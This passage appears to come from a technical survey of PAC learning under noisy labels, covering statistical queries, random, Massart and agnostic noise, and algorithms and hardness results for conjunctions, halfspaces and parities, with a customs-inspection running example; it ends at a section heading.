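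According to Balcan and Feldman, a guess η′ at the noise rate η is close enough if the ratio of 1 − 2η to 1 − 2η′ is within τ/4 of one. For τ = 0.02, the ratio must be within 0.005 of one. Near η = 0.45, where 1 − 2η is 0.1, the guess must therefore be within about 0.00025 of the true rate. An evenly spaced grid this fine would need about 900 guesses to cover noise rates from 0 to 0.45.

Kearns used evenly spaced guesses of the noise rate. Because only the ratio matters, however, the guesses need to be close together only near one half. Aslam and Decatur used this to reduce the number of guesses to order (1/τ) log(1/(1 − 2η_b)). In the example, about 230 guesses are enough. By the 1/ε² bound, the learner needs about 730,000 further examples to choose among the 230 resulting hypotheses with ε = δ = 0.05.

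### Conjunctions, without trusting any single example

The deletion shortcut drops a condition as soon as one example labelled "smuggler" violates it. Suppose the target requires a smuggler to be nervous, and one traveller in ten is calm. If 5% of labels are wrong, each new example has a 0.5% chance of being a calm traveller labelled "smuggler", which would make the learner delete the requirement to be nervous. More data makes the algorithm worse, because the chance of at least one such example rises from 71% with 250 examples to over 99% with 1,000.

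The remedy is to delete a condition only if smugglers violate it often enough to matter. For each condition z, let p(z) be the probability that a random traveller is a smuggler and violates z. If z belongs to the target, every smuggler satisfies it, so p(z) is zero. A large p(z) therefore means that z is not in the target and that a hypothesis including it would miss many smugglers.

The learner makes a statistical query for each p(z) and deletes z if the answer exceeds τ. It never deletes a condition in the target, so the hypothesis never classifies an innocent traveller as a smuggler. The hypothesis may keep unnecessary conditions, but each has p(z) at most 2τ. With n attributes there are 2n possible conditions, so the hypothesis misses smugglers with probability at most 4nτ. Setting τ = ε/(4n) keeps the clean error within ε.

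The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* gives a slightly more elaborate version that also drops conditions almost every traveller satisfies. Diochnos points out that keeping those conditions does little harm.

Under RCN, the learner must correct the frequencies before comparing them with τ. If a share u of travellers violate z and a share s both violate z and carry the label "smuggler", the general correction becomes

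p(z) = (s − ηu) / (1 − 2η).

The subtraction removes the number of wrong labels expected in a group of that size. The table uses two conditions at η = 0.2 to show why this is necessary.

| Condition | In the target? | Travellers who violate it | Of all travellers, violate it with label "smuggler" | Corrected p(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | Yes | 80% | 16% | 0 |
| Has a companion | No | 40% | 14% | 10% |

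The raw frequency is higher for the condition that belongs to the target, so no cut-off on the raw frequencies could separate the two conditions correctly. After the correction, they are easy to tell apart.

For 20 attributes and ε = 0.1, τ is 0.00125. With δ = 0.05 and a known noise rate of 0.2, about 6.6 million examples are enough for all 40 conditions together, by Hoeffding's inequality. Minimising disagreements would need only about 1,400 examples, but the search for the best conjunction could take exponential time. The statistical query algorithm only has to count how often travellers violate each condition, so it can process millions of examples quickly.

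Part of this large number comes from the crude analysis, but the approach itself can also be inefficient. Jackson (2001), in *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries*, showed that algorithms derived from statistical queries are not always the most efficient ones that tolerate random noise.

### Which algorithms convert

Kearns found that practically every class with a known efficient algorithm for clean data also had an efficient statistical query algorithm. Some of the existing algorithms, such as one for constant-depth circuits under the uniform distribution, needed no redesign because they already relied only on averages. The circuit algorithm's running time is somewhat more than polynomial, as is that of its noise-tolerant version.

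Other algorithms needed changes like those for conjunctions. An axis-aligned rectangle assigns the label 1 to points whose coordinates all lie within certain ranges. The usual algorithm picks the smallest rectangle that contains all the examples labelled 1, so one distant point wrongly labelled 1 can make it much too large. Kearns's version divides each axis into intervals that contain about equally many instances and estimates the share of 1s in each interval. It then moves in from each end of the axis and places a side of the rectangle at the first interval where this share is clearly above zero. It needs unlabelled instances to choose the intervals, but RCN doesn't alter the instances.

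The conversion also covers decision lists (chains of if–then–else tests) and unions of rectangles in the plane. For conjunctions that use only k of n attributes, Kearns adapted an algorithm by David Haussler. It first removes the conditions that smugglers violate, then builds the conjunction greedily from the rest, each time adding a condition that rules out many innocent travellers. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of n, as in Haussler's version, but with the cube of k instead of linearly.

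Halfspaces can also be learned from statistical queries, though less directly. Parity functions are the main exception, since Kearns proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn them. Anagnostides, Gouleakis and Marashian (2020) observe in *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* that most algorithms known to tolerate RCN either came from the statistical query model or fit easily into it.

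### When the flip rate varies

The correction works because 1 − 2η is the same for every instance, though it can vary over time. Kearns considered an adversary who fixes a separate flip rate for each draw in advance, with the average rate over the first m draws at most η < 1/2 for every m. For example, a faulty scanner might mislabel a hundred travellers in a row and then work perfectly for a week. If the learner shuffles the sample, the errors look almost exactly like ordinary random flips, because the faults were equally likely to affect any kind of traveller.

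Under Massart noise, the flip rate η(x) depends on the instance, and the label part of a query becomes

E[b(x)·y] = E[(1 − 2η(x))·b(x)·f(x)].

The factor 1 − 2η(x) is now inside the average, so in general the learner cannot remove it by dividing by a single number. Balcan and Feldman identify an exception. If η̄ is the average flip rate, then

E[b(x)·y] = (1 − 2η̄)·E[b(x)·f(x)] − 2E[(η(x) − η̄)·b(x)·f(x)].

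When the variation in η(x) is unrelated to the query or the target, the last term is close to zero and the usual correction still works. This would happen, for example, if each instance's flip rate were drawn independently at random and no instance were very common.

Massart noise allows much less convenient patterns. In the earlier example, 10% of travellers carry bulky luggage, their inspections are wrong 40% of the time, and all other inspections are correct. Suppose that neither smugglers nor solitary travellers ever carry bulky luggage. The target contains the condition "no bulky luggage" but not "has a companion". The average flip rate is 0.04, and the table shows the corrected p(z) for two guesses.

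| Condition | True p(z) | Corrected with 0.04 | Corrected with 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bulky luggage | 0 | 3.9% | 0 |
| Has a companion | 10% | 9.1% | −30% |

With a guess of 0.04, the learner deletes the luggage condition, which is part of the target. With a guess of 0.4, it keeps the companion condition and misses every solitary smuggler. Trying more guesses does not help, because the luggage query needs a guess near 0.4 and the companion query needs one near zero.

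Anagnostides and colleagues describe a partial repair, which they credit to Chen and colleagues (2020). It applies to correlational queries, where a(x) is zero and only the label part remains. Consider a new distribution D′ that gives each instance a weight proportional to D(x)(1 − 2η(x)). Then

E[b(x)·y] = Z × the average of b(x)·f(x) under D′,

where Z is the average of 1 − 2η(x) under D. The noisy labels therefore give the same answers, up to one unknown factor, as clean labels on a different population of travellers. In the luggage example, Z is 0.92, and the share of travellers with bulky luggage falls from 10% under D to 2.2% under D′. The learner tries a series of guesses for Z, runs the algorithm for each, and keeps the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements. Any hypothesis with clean error ε under D′ has a noisy error of at most OPT + ε under D.

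The algorithm has to work for D′, which the learner does not know. If it must work for every distribution, correlational queries alone are rarely enough. The only class Anagnostides and colleagues know to be learnable this way is the trivial one in which each rule assigns the label 1 to a single point.

Ordinary queries also require the average of a(x) under D′, which the learner cannot compute without knowing how the flip rate varies. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if every example comes with its own flip probability, the learner can convert any statistical query algorithm by reweighting the instances. They conclude that the main difficulty is not knowing where the noise falls, rather than the randomness of the labels. In practice, a learner might roughly estimate an example's flip probability from disagreement among several experts who label it.

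### Adversarial errors and the tolerance of a query

Under agnostic noise, there may be no useful list of flip probabilities. If a share η of the labels are wrong, they can shift the average of b(x)·y by as much as 2η in either direction when b takes values between −1 and 1. The size and direction of the shift depend on where the adversary put the errors, so the learner cannot recover the true average by dividing by a fixed factor. Two different targets can produce the same noisy averages for every query.

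*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) extends statistical queries to agnostic learning by letting the learner ask for averages over the noisy distribution P, so it doesn't need to correct for the noise. But Reyzin (2020) reports in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* that efficient statistical query algorithms cannot learn even conjunctions agnostically, although they learn them easily under RCN.

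Statistical queries still offer some protection against an adversary, because the learner allows for an error of τ in every answer. For a query with values of 0 and 1, replacing a fraction η of the examples changes the average by at most η. If η is at most τ/2 and the sample is large enough to keep the sampling error below τ/2, every answer stays within its tolerance and the algorithm succeeds without any correction. As Aslam and Decatur recount, Decatur showed in 1993 that statistical query algorithms can tolerate malicious noise at a rate proportional to τ.

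For conjunctions, this protection is small. With 20 attributes and ε = 0.1, half of the tolerance is about 0.06%, whereas Kearns and Li's general conversion tolerates 0.41% and the absolute limit is 9.1%. The tolerance is low because the algorithm's possible errors add up over 40 conditions, so each one has to be tiny.

A better choice of queries can raise the tolerable rate. Reyzin cites a theorem by Aslam and Decatur that any class with an efficient statistical query algorithm is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at a rate of order ε, up to logarithmic factors. The rate can still fall as the class becomes richer. Their general method uses a tolerance of order ε/k, where k is the statistical query dimension, the largest number of rules in the class that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

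Random and malicious errors can also occur together. Decatur, in *Learning in Hybrid Noise Environments Using Statistical Queries*, found a smooth trade-off between the amounts of each that a learner can tolerate. This is probably because correcting for random flips requires dividing by 1 − 2η, which magnifies both the sampling error and the adversary's effect on the label part of a query. At η = 0.45, this multiplies the adversary's effect by ten, so the learner can tolerate only about a tenth as much malicious noise as it could without random flips.

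## Halfspaces under random, Massart and agnostic noise

A halfspace assigns each attribute of a traveller a number of points, positive or negative, and the official stops anyone whose total reaches a cut-off. Conjunctions are halfspaces, and so are disjunctions such as "nervous or travelling alone". When every label is right, linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can find in polynomial time a halfspace that fits all the examples. When some labels are wrong, usually no halfspace fits them all. Efficient algorithms can still learn the target under RCN. Under Massart noise they can only achieve an error rate that matches the maximum flip rate, and under agnostic noise they probably cannot do better than a coin toss.

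A halfspace with weight vector w labels an instance x as +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x. An extra attribute with a constant value can absorb the threshold, so the boundary passes through the origin. If w has length 1, then |w·x| is the distance of x from the boundary. When all instances have length at most 1, the margin γ is the smallest distance of any instance from the target's boundary.

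### Correcting the Perceptron for random flips

The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958, updates its weights w whenever its prediction differs from an example's label. It adds x to w if the label is +1 and subtracts x if the label is −1. On clean data with margin γ, it makes at most 1/γ² updates. Under RCN the updates never stop, because even the target contradicts a fraction η of the labels, and many updates move w in the wrong direction.

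The remedy is to take a small step on examples whose labels agree with w as well. The step has size 1 − η when the label contradicts w and η when it agrees. Suppose η = 0.2. On an instance that w classifies correctly, 20% of labels contradict w and push it with strength 0.8, while 80% agree and push it the other way with strength 0.2, so the pushes cancel on average. On an instance that w misclassifies, 80% of labels push it towards the correct classification with strength 0.8 and 20% push it away with strength 0.2, for a net push of 0.6. On average, then, only the instances that w misclassifies move it, with strength 1 − 2η. Statistical query algorithms use the same correction.

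Tom Bylander's *Learning Linear Threshold Functions in the Presence of Classification Noise* (1994) used a modified Perceptron of this kind to learn halfspaces under RCN in time polynomial in the number of attributes and 1/γ. But γ can be exponentially small when attributes are numbers with b binary digits, because two travellers on opposite sides of the boundary may differ only in the last digit.

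### How Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala removed the margin

*A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions* (Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala, 1996) gave the first algorithm for random classification noise whose running time does not depend on the margin. The algorithm first ensures that, for any boundary, a reasonable share of instances lies well away from that boundary.

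Outliers can prevent this. If one traveller in a million declares goods worth a billion dollars, then after scaling, everyone else is almost at the origin. An instance x is an outlier if, for some direction v, (v·x)² is more than β times its average over all instances. Blum and his co-authors proved that deleting a small fraction of the instances leaves no outliers, with β only polynomial in the number of attributes n and the number of digits b.

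The algorithm can then stretch the space so that (v·x)² averages 1 for every unit vector v. Because (v·x)² never exceeds β, at least a fraction 1/(2β) of instances must have (v·x)² ≥ 1/2 for the average to reach 1. No instance is longer than √β, so if the algorithm then rescales every instance to length 1, which does not change its classification, at least a fraction 1/(2β) of them lie at distance σ = 1/√(2β) or more from any given boundary. This is much weaker than a margin, because the other instances may lie at any distance from the boundary.

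The next step is a Perceptron that ignores mistakes close to its own boundary. It starts from a random w of length 1. When it finds a misclassified instance x at a relative distance of at least σ, it removes from w the component that points along x. Two things follow:

- w becomes shorter by a factor of at least √(1 − σ²).
- The product w·w*, where w* is the target's weight vector, does not fall, because w and w* give x scores of opposite sign.

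A vector cannot be shorter than its component along w*, so this process must end. About one in six random starting vectors w has w·w* of at least 1/√n, and from such a start the algorithm makes at most ln(n)/σ² corrections, or 300 for 20 attributes and σ = 0.1. When no corrections remain, w correctly classifies every instance far from its boundary.

With noisy labels, the algorithm cannot tell which instances it has misclassified. It can instead use the average of all the distant misclassified instances, each multiplied by its correct label, which works as well as any single one. It can estimate this average from noisy data by dividing out the factor 1 − 2η.

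The resulting rule is a weak hypothesis, slightly better than guessing overall, because it is reliable on the distant instances but no better than guessing on the rest. The learner keeps the rule's labels for the distant instances, sets those instances aside and repeats the process on the remainder. Each round classifies roughly 1/β of the remaining instances, so after about β ln(1/ε) rounds less than a fraction ε of the instances are left. The final hypothesis is a list of halfspaces applied in order. Edith Cohen found an efficient algorithm in 1997 that outputs a single halfspace.

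This procedure can make the clean error arbitrarily small. The noise shrinks every average by the same known factor, so a larger sample makes each round as accurate as desired.

### Reaching η + ε under Massart noise

Under Massart noise the four-to-one balance no longer holds. If η is 0.2 but an instance's label is wrong only 5% of the time, a w that classifies it correctly receives a push of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 in its favour and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 against. A few distant instances with clean labels can therefore outweigh many mistakes near the boundary, and the learner does not know which instances have clean labels.

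Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn even disjunctions under Massart noise. Three decades later, no efficient algorithm was known to reach even a noisy error of 49% on a disjunction with at most 1% Massart noise. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave an efficient algorithm that learns all halfspaces to a noisy error of η + ε.

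They start from a loss function known as LeakyReLU, whose gradient steps are the unequal steps described above. It charges w an amount (1 − λ)|w·x| when w contradicts the label and credits it with λ|w·x| when w agrees. Averaged over the possible labels of x, the loss is

(err(x) − λ) × |w·x|,

where err(x) is the probability that w contradicts the label of x. The algorithm sets λ to η + ε. For the target, err(x) is the flip rate η(x), which never exceeds η, so every instance contributes a negative amount and the total is at most −γε. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can find a w whose total loss is also negative.

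Such a w may still be a poor rule. Suppose η = 0.2 and λ = 0.21, and gradient descent has found the following:

| Distance from the boundary of w | Share of instances | Noisy error there | Contribution to the loss | Noisy error at this distance or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30% | 5% | −0.038 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 25% | +0.005 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | +0.016 | 33% |

The loss is negative, about −0.018, yet the overall noisy error is 33%. The errors are concentrated near the boundary, where they contribute little to the loss. Beyond a distance of 0.4 from it, the noisy error is only 15%.

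A good region like this always exists. If a cut-off T is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an instance at distance 0.8 lies beyond it with probability 0.8. Weighting instances by distance is therefore the same as averaging over all cut-offs, and the loss is the average, over T, of the total of err(x) − λ for instances beyond T. If that average is negative, the total is negative for at least one T, and the noisy error beyond that cut-off is below λ.

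The algorithm finds such a cut-off by testing candidates on a sample, uses w to label the instances beyond it, and repeats the procedure on the remaining instances. These still have Massart noise around the same target, so the argument applies again. Each round labels at least a fraction of order γε of the remaining instances, and the algorithm stops when less than a fraction ε of all instances remains. The noisy error is at most about η + ε in each labeled region, and therefore also for the whole list.

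With a margin, this takes about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples, ignoring logarithms. Without one, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the outlier removal of Blum and his co-authors and need about d³b³/ε⁵ examples in d dimensions. Both algorithms build a list from the outside in, but the older one always uses the same cut-off and fails under Massart noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that minimising a convex loss of this type fails as a way to classify all instances at once. For every such loss there is a case, even with a margin, where the minimiser is no better than a guess.

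Whether a noisy error of η + ε is close to optimal depends on how the noise is distributed across instances. If η is 0.2 and every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, OPT is also 0.2, so the hypothesis is nearly optimal and its clean error is at most ε/0.6. But if only 1% of instances have that 20% chance and the rest are always labeled correctly, OPT is 0.002. The guarantee is still 0.2 + ε, and the clean error may be about as high.

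### Evidence that η is the limit

A learner with enough time can reach error OPT + ε, so the gap between η and OPT is purely computational. Three results suggest that no efficient algorithm can close this gap.

Diakonikolas and Kane proved that efficient statistical query algorithms cannot achieve error below a constant fraction of η, even when OPT tends to zero as the number of attributes grows. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised the bound to η itself, which matches the error of the 2019 algorithm. This result holds when every flip rate is either 0 or η and almost all instances have a rate of 0.

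In Nasser and Tiegel's construction, a fraction 1 − η of the labels are +1, so the rule "always +1" has a noisy error of η. The instances look Gaussian in every direction except a hidden one, along which instances labelled +1 and −1 occupy alternating narrow stripes that hardly overlap. Anyone who knew this direction could predict almost every label. But the instances with each label match the moments of a Gaussian (its mean, variance and so on) so closely that finding the direction takes too many statistical queries, or queries of too fine a tolerance. The stripes do not form a halfspace in the original attributes, but a polynomial can describe them. If each product of attributes in the polynomial is treated as a new attribute, the rule becomes a halfspace in a much larger space.

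*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) largely rules out escaping this bound by using individual examples. The proof relies on the Learning with Errors problem, which is to tell slightly noisy linear equations in a secret vector from random ones. If this takes nearly exponential time, as cryptographers widely believe, then no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can push the noisy error below a constant fraction of η. The proof converts noisy equations into a sample that some halfspace fits up to a little Massart noise, and random equations into a sample whose labels are almost independent of the instances, so a learner with low noisy error would tell the two apart.

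Given these results, assuming that noise is rare helps the learner little. The problem becomes easy when OPT is as low as about log(d)/d, because the learner can use Kearns and Li's method of drawing new samples until one contains no wrong labels, then fit a halfspace to that sample by linear programming. The hardness results apply when OPT shrinks only slightly more slowly than this.

Nasser and Tiegel also cover the case η = 1/2, in which a few instances may have completely random labels. Efficient statistical query algorithms then do no better than random guessing, even if such instances are a vanishing fraction of the total. The same is true under Tsybakov noise.

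### With a margin, Massart noise needs no more data than random noise

The 2019 algorithm was efficient in theory but needed a very large sample. In January 2025, two groups independently reduced the sample size to the best known for RCN. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its last column uses γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Every entry except the first is for a polynomial-time algorithm with a noisy error of η + ε.

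| Setting | Output | Examples | For γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCN or Massart noise, unlimited time | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε) | 2,000 |
| RCN, 2023 | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |
| Massart noise, 2019 | List of halfspaces | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 3.2 billion |
| Massart noise, 2020 | Halfspace | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 80 million |
| Massart noise, January 2025 | Halfspace | 1/(γ²ε²) | 40,000 |

Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, explain why the earlier methods needed so many examples. Both the 2019 algorithm and its 2020 successor, by Chen and colleagues, work on one region at a time. A region may hold only a fraction ε of the instances, so the learner discards most of its examples. Estimating an error rate within the region to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² of the remaining examples, which brings the total to at least about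 1/ε³.

The new algorithms use every example. The LeakyReLU loss fails because it weights instances by their distance from the boundary. Dividing by that distance would leave err(x) − λ, which measures the noisy error directly, but the resulting function is non-convex and hard to minimise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead divide each Perceptron step by γ plus the instance's distance from the current boundary. Adding γ prevents huge steps when an instance lies almost on the boundary. Apart from this division, their algorithm, the Perspectron, is the Perceptron with unequal steps, and it runs in time of order d/(γ²ε⁴). Diakonikolas and Zarifis divide by the distance or γ/2, whichever is larger, and report a time of order d/(γ²ε³).

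The title of Chandrasekaran and colleagues' paper states that Massart noise "is No Harder than Random". This is true of the number of examples needed to reach a noisy error of η + ε. The best known efficient algorithms need about as many when the flip rate varies below η as when it equals η everywhere. It does not mean that they recover the target equally well. With a constant flip rate, OPT equals η, but under Massart noise OPT can be far lower, and the hardness results suggest that a learner cannot efficiently achieve a correspondingly lower error.

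With unlimited computing time, a learner would still need fewer samples by a factor of 1/ε, as under RCN, and the lower bounds for efficient statistical query algorithms under RCN apply here too. However, the term in those bounds that grows as 1/ε² depends less strongly on γ than the algorithms' sample complexity of 1/(γ²ε²). Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote the term as 1/(√γ·ε²), and Diakonikolas and Zarifis quote it as 1/(γε²). Some improvement may therefore be possible when γ and ε are both small.

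### Agnostic noise and the coin toss

Under agnostic noise, distribution-free algorithms appear unable to achieve a noisy error even slightly below one half.

The earliest results of this strength concern proper learning, in which the output must itself be a halfspace. Doing better than random guessing is then NP-hard. For example, even if some halfspace fits 99.9% of the examples, finding one that fits 50.1% is NP-hard. Feldman and colleagues proved this for real-valued attributes, and Guruswami and Raghavendra proved it for Boolean attributes, as Kou and Meka (2025) recount in *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*.

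Amit Daniely gave evidence in 2016 that a learner cannot avoid this obstacle even if it may output any hypothesis, as the list-building algorithms for RCN and Massart noise may. His argument uses long lists of constraints, each of which states whether the number of ones among a few randomly chosen bits is odd or even. He assumed that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a purely random list from one that some assignment of the bits almost satisfies. His reduction turns an almost satisfiable list into examples that a halfspace almost fits, and a random list into examples whose labels cannot be predicted. An efficient learner that predicts better than a coin toss whenever a halfspace almost fits the examples could therefore distinguish the two kinds of list.

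Daniely also proved an unconditional bound for statistical query algorithms. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, it shows that no efficient algorithm of this type can reach a noisy error of 1/2 − 1/d^c, for some constant c > 0, even when OPT tends to zero. Stefan Tiegel later showed that doing better than random guessing is hard, assuming the hardness of a lattice problem of the kind used in cryptography.

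Conjunctions are much simpler than general halfspaces, but they are hard to learn in this model for a related reason. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie showed in 1994 that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas with clean labels. A DNF formula is a list of conjunctions joined by "or", such as "nervous and alone, or carrying a briefcase and in a hurry". Researchers have looked for an efficient distribution-free DNF learner since Valiant's first papers on the subject.

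The argument is short. Suppose the target is a DNF formula with s conjunctions, and half of all travellers are smugglers. Together the s conjunctions cover every smuggler, so one of them covers at least a share 1/s of the smugglers, and none of them covers an innocent traveller. Used alone, that conjunction is wrong only about the smugglers it misses, so its error is at most

1/2 − 1/(2s).

With ten conjunctions, this is 45%. An agnostic learner treats the rest of the formula as noise and finds a hypothesis that is almost as good. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many hypotheses that are slightly better than guessing into a very accurate one. An agnostic learner for halfspaces would work equally well, because every conjunction is a halfspace.

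The same reduction fails under RCN because random flips cannot produce the pattern of errors it creates. To a learner of single conjunctions, the smugglers covered by the other conjunctions look mislabelled, and these errors fall only on particular kinds of traveller, never on the innocent.

### What Gaussian instances buy back

All of these hardness results depend on carefully arranged instances. Many no longer hold, or become much weaker, if the learner can assume that the instances follow a well-behaved distribution.

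The standard assumption is that the d attributes are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. For boundaries through the origin, the clean error of a hypothesis is then its angle to the target divided by 180 degrees. A thin band of half-width t around any such boundary contains a fraction of about 0.8t of the instances, so some data always lies close to the boundary, but never too much. An algorithm can therefore concentrate on a narrow band around its current boundary, where the remaining mistakes matter most, and gradually turn the boundary towards the target.

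In the table, c stands for a positive constant that differs from row to row, and "polynomial" means polynomial in d and 1/ε.

| Noise, with Gaussian instances | Noisy error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Massart, η below 1/2, boundary through the origin | OPT + ε | Polynomial |
| Massart, η below 1/2, any boundary | OPT + ε | d^(c·log(1/ε)) |
| Agnostic | A constant multiple of OPT, plus ε | Polynomial |
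| Agnostic | (1 + μ)·OPT + ε | Polynomial for each fixed μ > 0 |
| Agnostic | OPT + ε | d^(c/ε²) |

The first algorithm for Massart noise under such assumptions, published in 2015, worked only when the maximum flip rate η was at most about one in a million. Later algorithms work for any η below one half. The problem is harder when the boundary need not pass through the origin. The usual trick of adding a constant attribute no longer helps, because a constant attribute is not Gaussian.

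Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution*, found that the difficulty depends on p, the share of instances on the smaller side of the target's boundary. For p above ε, their algorithm takes time d^(c·log(1/p)), up to a factor polynomial in 1/ε, and they prove a matching lower bound for statistical query algorithms. If smugglers are 30% of travellers, the time is polynomial, but the exponent grows as they become rarer. When η may equal one half, even boundaries through the origin need an exponent of order log(1/ε).

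A larger exponent of this kind is still much better than the agnostic one. With d = 100, ε = 0.1 and the constants set to 1, d^(log(1/ε)) is about 40,000, while d^(1/ε²) is 10^200.

For agnostic noise, the price of asking for OPT + ε instead of a multiple of OPT seems unavoidable. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noisy error of

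OPT + 1/(log d)^(1/2 + c)

for any c > 0, if Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Earlier work had shown this only for classes that include boundaries away from the origin. Their result almost meets the known algorithms, which get within about 1/√(log d) of OPT in slightly more than polynomial time.

These guarantees may not hold if the instances are not Gaussian, and the learner may be unable to tell. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that either rejects the data or outputs a hypothesis with a certificate that its noisy error is at most OPT + ε. The certificate is valid with high probability whatever the data, and the algorithm rarely rejects data that satisfy the assumptions. To check a hypothesis, the algorithm cuts the space into thin slices parallel to the boundary. It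 tests whether the share and spread of instances in each slice match a Gaussian, and whether the labels in any simple region of the slice mostly disagree with the hypothesis. The running time is d^k, where k is about 1/(1 − 2η)² times a power of log(1/ε).

### Yes-or-no attributes

The travellers in the customs hall have yes-or-no attributes, so each one corresponds to a corner of a hypercube. The Gaussian methods fail here even if every corner is equally likely. A rule that gives one point each to two attributes and ignores the rest gives every traveller a total of 0, 1 or 2, so a large share of travellers can lie exactly on a boundary with no others close to it.

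Until recently, every algorithm for agnostic noise on the hypercube took more than polynomial time. One reaches error OPT + ε in time d^(c/ε²). Another, from 2008, has error bounded by a fixed power of OPT, plus ε, and runs in time polynomial in d but exponential in a power of 1/ε. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the same kind of guarantee as the 2008 algorithm in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Its algorithm also tolerates nasty noise.

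The algorithm first identifies the few attributes with the most influence on the label. If these almost entirely determine the label, linear programming on a small sample can find their weights, since a small enough sample probably contains no wrong labels. Otherwise, the weighted sum of the many minor attributes is approximately Gaussian. The probability of a positive label given only the influential attributes then changes smoothly with their weighted sum, and the algorithm can use this relationship to estimate their weights. It then fixes those weights and fits the minor ones by minimising a convex loss.

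The guarantee is a theoretical milestone more than a practical one. The proof gives a noisy error of order OPT^(1/25) + ε. If the hidden constant is 1 and OPT is 1%, the first term is 83%, which is worse than random guessing. For that term to be 10%, OPT would have to be 10^(−25). The exponent 1/25 is probably not the best possible.

Kou and Meka relax the goal instead of fixing the distribution. They compare the learner's error with the lowest error any halfspace can achieve when each attribute it reads is wrong with probability σ. A halfspace that needs every attribute to be correct has high error under this noise, so the benchmark is usually easier to match than OPT. For a broad family of distributions on the hypercube without heavy tails, their algorithm's error is within ε of this benchmark. The running time is polynomial in the number of attributes when σ and ε are fixed, but the exponent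 grows as a power of 1/(σε).

### When a constant flip rate is the harder case

Massart noise with a maximum rate of η looks at least as hard as RCN at rate η, because it includes RCN as a special case. Particular patterns of varying noise can still be easier than RCN, even when some of their flip rates are higher than RCN's constant rate. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study Gaussian data where only a small fraction p, comparable to ε, lies on one side of the target's boundary.

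Suppose 1% of examples are positive. With clean labels, the average positive example points in the direction of the target's weight vector, so a learner can find that direction by averaging the positives. Under RCN at η = 0.2, 20.6% of examples are labelled positive, and 96% of those are negatives from across the distribution. The average of these mislabelled examples is close to the origin, and there are so many of them that they obscure the target's direction. Efficient algorithms for this case need about d/ε² examples, although d/ε would be enough with unlimited time, and a lower bound for statistical query algorithms suggests that efficient algorithms cannot close this gap.

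Now suppose that inspectors err mostly near the boundary, at a rate that falls steadily with distance from it. Even if the labels right at the boundary are coin tosses, the innocent travellers mistaken for smugglers tend to resemble smugglers. The average of these travellers points in roughly the right direction, so the wrong labels strengthen the signal. Mazumdar and his co-authors prove that averaging the rare examples then finds the direction from about d/ε examples, and that setting the cut-off takes another 1/ε². For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the total is 110,000 examples instead of 10 million.

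The same direction can serve as a starting point for learning from randomly flipped labels. A learner that has about d/ε examples with borderline errors needs only about d/ε + 1/ε² more with random flips, because the step that needs many examples under RCN is finding a rough direction.

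## Parity functions: where random noise is hard

Unlike conjunctions and halfspaces, parity functions probably cannot be learned efficiently when random flips corrupt the labels. They are among the easiest classes to learn from clean labels, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that learns them when random noise flips even 10% of the labels. This problem, called learning parity with noise, is unsolved even when every instance is equally likely.

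A parity function has a secret list of attributes and outputs 1 if an instance has an odd number of them. In the customs hall, a gang might have its couriers always show an odd number of signs from such a list, while everyone else shows an even number. If each sign is present half the time, an official who checks all but one of the listed signs still has to guess whether someone is a courier.

### Solving equations when every label is right

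Write the attributes of a traveller as bits x₁, …, xₙ, and let sᵢ be 1 if attribute i is on the secret list and 0 otherwise. The label is then

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (mod 2),

where 1 + 1 = 0. Each example is therefore a linear equation in the unknown bits s. With three attributes, three examples can be enough:

| Attributes | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
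| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the list contains attributes 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination does this systematically. For m equations in d unknowns, it takes time of order md², according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). With 100 attributes, slightly more than 100 random examples and about a million steps are enough to find the list.

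### What a few wrong labels do to the equations

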